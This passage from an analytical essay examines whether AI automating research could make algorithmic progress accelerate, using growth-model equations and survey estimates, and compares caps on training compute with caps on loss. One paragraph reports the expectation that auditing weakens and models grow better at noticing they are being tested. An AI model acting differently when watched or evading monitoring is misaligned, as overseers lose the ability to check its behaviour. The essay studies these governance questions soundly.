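Both forecasts treat algorithmic progress as a given rate or as a by-product of compute. If AI systems take over the work of finding better algorithms, effective compute could grow quickly on the same hardware. Whitfill and colleagues assume this has not happened, and say their model holds only until it does.

AI already speeds up research, but how much is disputed. Todd reports that the median Anthropic researcher surveyed in February 2026 felt twice as productive with Claude Opus 4.6, and that the average estimate for Mythos was fourfold. He distrusts such surveys because a METR study found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research estimated the real gain at about 1.6-fold.

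Researchers also need compute for their experiments, so a gain in their productivity speeds up progress by less. Todd reckons that 1.6-fold productivity means about 1.2-fold faster progress, and Anthropic reckons that even fourfold productivity would less than double the pace. Both figures are consistent with a formula that Whitfill and colleagues use in an appendix:

research effort = compute^(1−α) × labour^α

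With α at about 0.39, multiplying labour by 1.6 multiplies effort by 1.2, and multiplying labour by 4 multiplies effort by 1.7. In the growth model, if progress is 1.2 times as fast, excess loss shrinks each year to 0.64 of its previous value instead of 0.69.

The estimates rose later in the year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on Anthropic's internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) estimates the speed-up from additional labour at about twofold. Because only labour had accelerated, he argues that this rules out the strongest bottleneck view, under which progress cannot speed up unless compute growth does too.

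This inference holds only if AI labour caused the speed-up. gw points to a backlog and nostalgebraist to the late arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning, and each would explain some of the speed-up without any feedback. Davidson replies that anyone who doubts the role of AI labour must accept that ordinary research effort yields more progress than people had thought, which also strengthens the feedback loop.

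Faster progress is not the same as accelerating progress. Davidson divides the loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The equations of Whitfill and colleagues can express all three. Let A be the factor by which better algorithms multiply compute, and suppose that AI supplies the labour, which grows as A^φ. If hardware stays fixed, then

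growth rate of A ∝ A^(αλφ − β)

φ measures the first link and α measures the second. In the third, λ measures how strongly effort drives progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates if αλφ is greater than β. Otherwise each improvement takes longer than the last, even if AI does all the work.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year while research compute grew at a similar rate, which puts λ/β at roughly 1. With α at 0.39, the threshold for φ is then about 2.5, so a tenfold algorithmic gain would have to multiply research labour by more than 300. Anthropic researchers' self-reported productivity grew at a rate of about 16-fold a year while effective compute grew perhaps 12- to 40-fold, which suggests a φ of about 1 or less, well short of the threshold. But the survey measured how much AI helps human researchers,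 and a company with fully automated research could also run far more copies of its models as they became cheaper to run.

The formula for research effort may also overstate what labour can contribute, since it lets labour substitute for compute without limit. If every new idea needs a large experiment, extra labour eventually adds nothing. Davidson thinks the most plausible bottleneck is one that takes effect later, and the twofold speed-up is not evidence against it. Algorithms that show their advantage only at large scale would make the bottleneck worse, although he counts METR's finding of "no foreseeable bottlenecks" as evidence against this. He thinks the feedback loop may or may not make progress keep accelerating. Even if it doesn't, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast. In the growth model, excess loss would then fall each year to between a half and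 a third of its previous level.

### A cap on compute or a cap on loss

Concern about this feedback is one reason developers have begun to discuss limits. Kaplan writes that developers must avoid, without human oversight, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Pachocki proposes "common limits" on loss and other measurements. In the passage that Davidmanheim quotes, developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to the current monitoring of models' written reasoning. Pachocki expects current auditing methods to work less well as loss falls towards 0.68–0.70, and models to become better at noticing that they are being tested.

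As algorithms improve, a limit on training compute allows models with lower loss, while a limit on loss is reached with less compute. Suppose a law limits training runs to 10^26 FLOP, and better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of three every year. The table compares that limit with a limit on loss, set at the level that a 10^26 FLOP run reaches today.

| Years after the cap | Excess loss that 10^26 FLOP can reach | FLOP needed to reach the loss cap |
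|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 4.1 × 10^23 |

A fixed cap on training compute becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. If algorithms cut the compute needed threefold a year, pretraining continues at about 44% of its earlier pace, and if they cut it tenfold, it continues almost as fast as under the old 12-fold trend. To hold excess loss constant, regulators would have to lower the cap by a factor of three every year, though published estimates of the right factor range from 1.5 to 64. A commentator known as Tenobrus, quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, prefers to base pacing on loss rather than compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

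The loss cap stays fixed, but more and more developers can reach it. After five years, a training run with 1/240 of the compute would be enough. An agreement among a few leading companies could hold at first and then fail because of companies that never signed it.

The loss cap also does not limit reinforcement learning, whereas a cap on total training compute would include it. According to Lorica, Kaplan objects that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

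The second objection implies that progress could jump when the cap is lifted. If algorithms improved threefold and available compute grew fourfold each year during a two-year pause at a loss limit, developers would restart with 144 times the effective compute. That would be enough to cut excess loss by more than half in a single run. If gw is right about a two-year backlog, OpenAI's sudden improvement in 2026 may have been a smaller jump of this kind.

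A common limit on loss also requires a consistent way to measure it. Davidmanheim objects that a single limit on loss per token would make Anthropic look much closer to the limit than OpenAI, because Anthropic splits text into smaller tokens. Testing every model on the same text and counting loss per character would remove that distortion. So would letting each company set limits on its own curve, which is how Kaplan describes the proposal.

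It is also hard to know how far away a given limit is, because the distance depends on the irreducible loss. Under the sixth-power rule, lowering GPT-6.2 Astra's loss from 0.761 to 0.70, the upper edge of Pachocki's range, takes about 2.3 times the effective compute if the irreducible loss is 0.30 and about 120 times if it is 0.65. At 12-fold growth a year, OpenAI would get there in four months in the first case and almost two years in the second.
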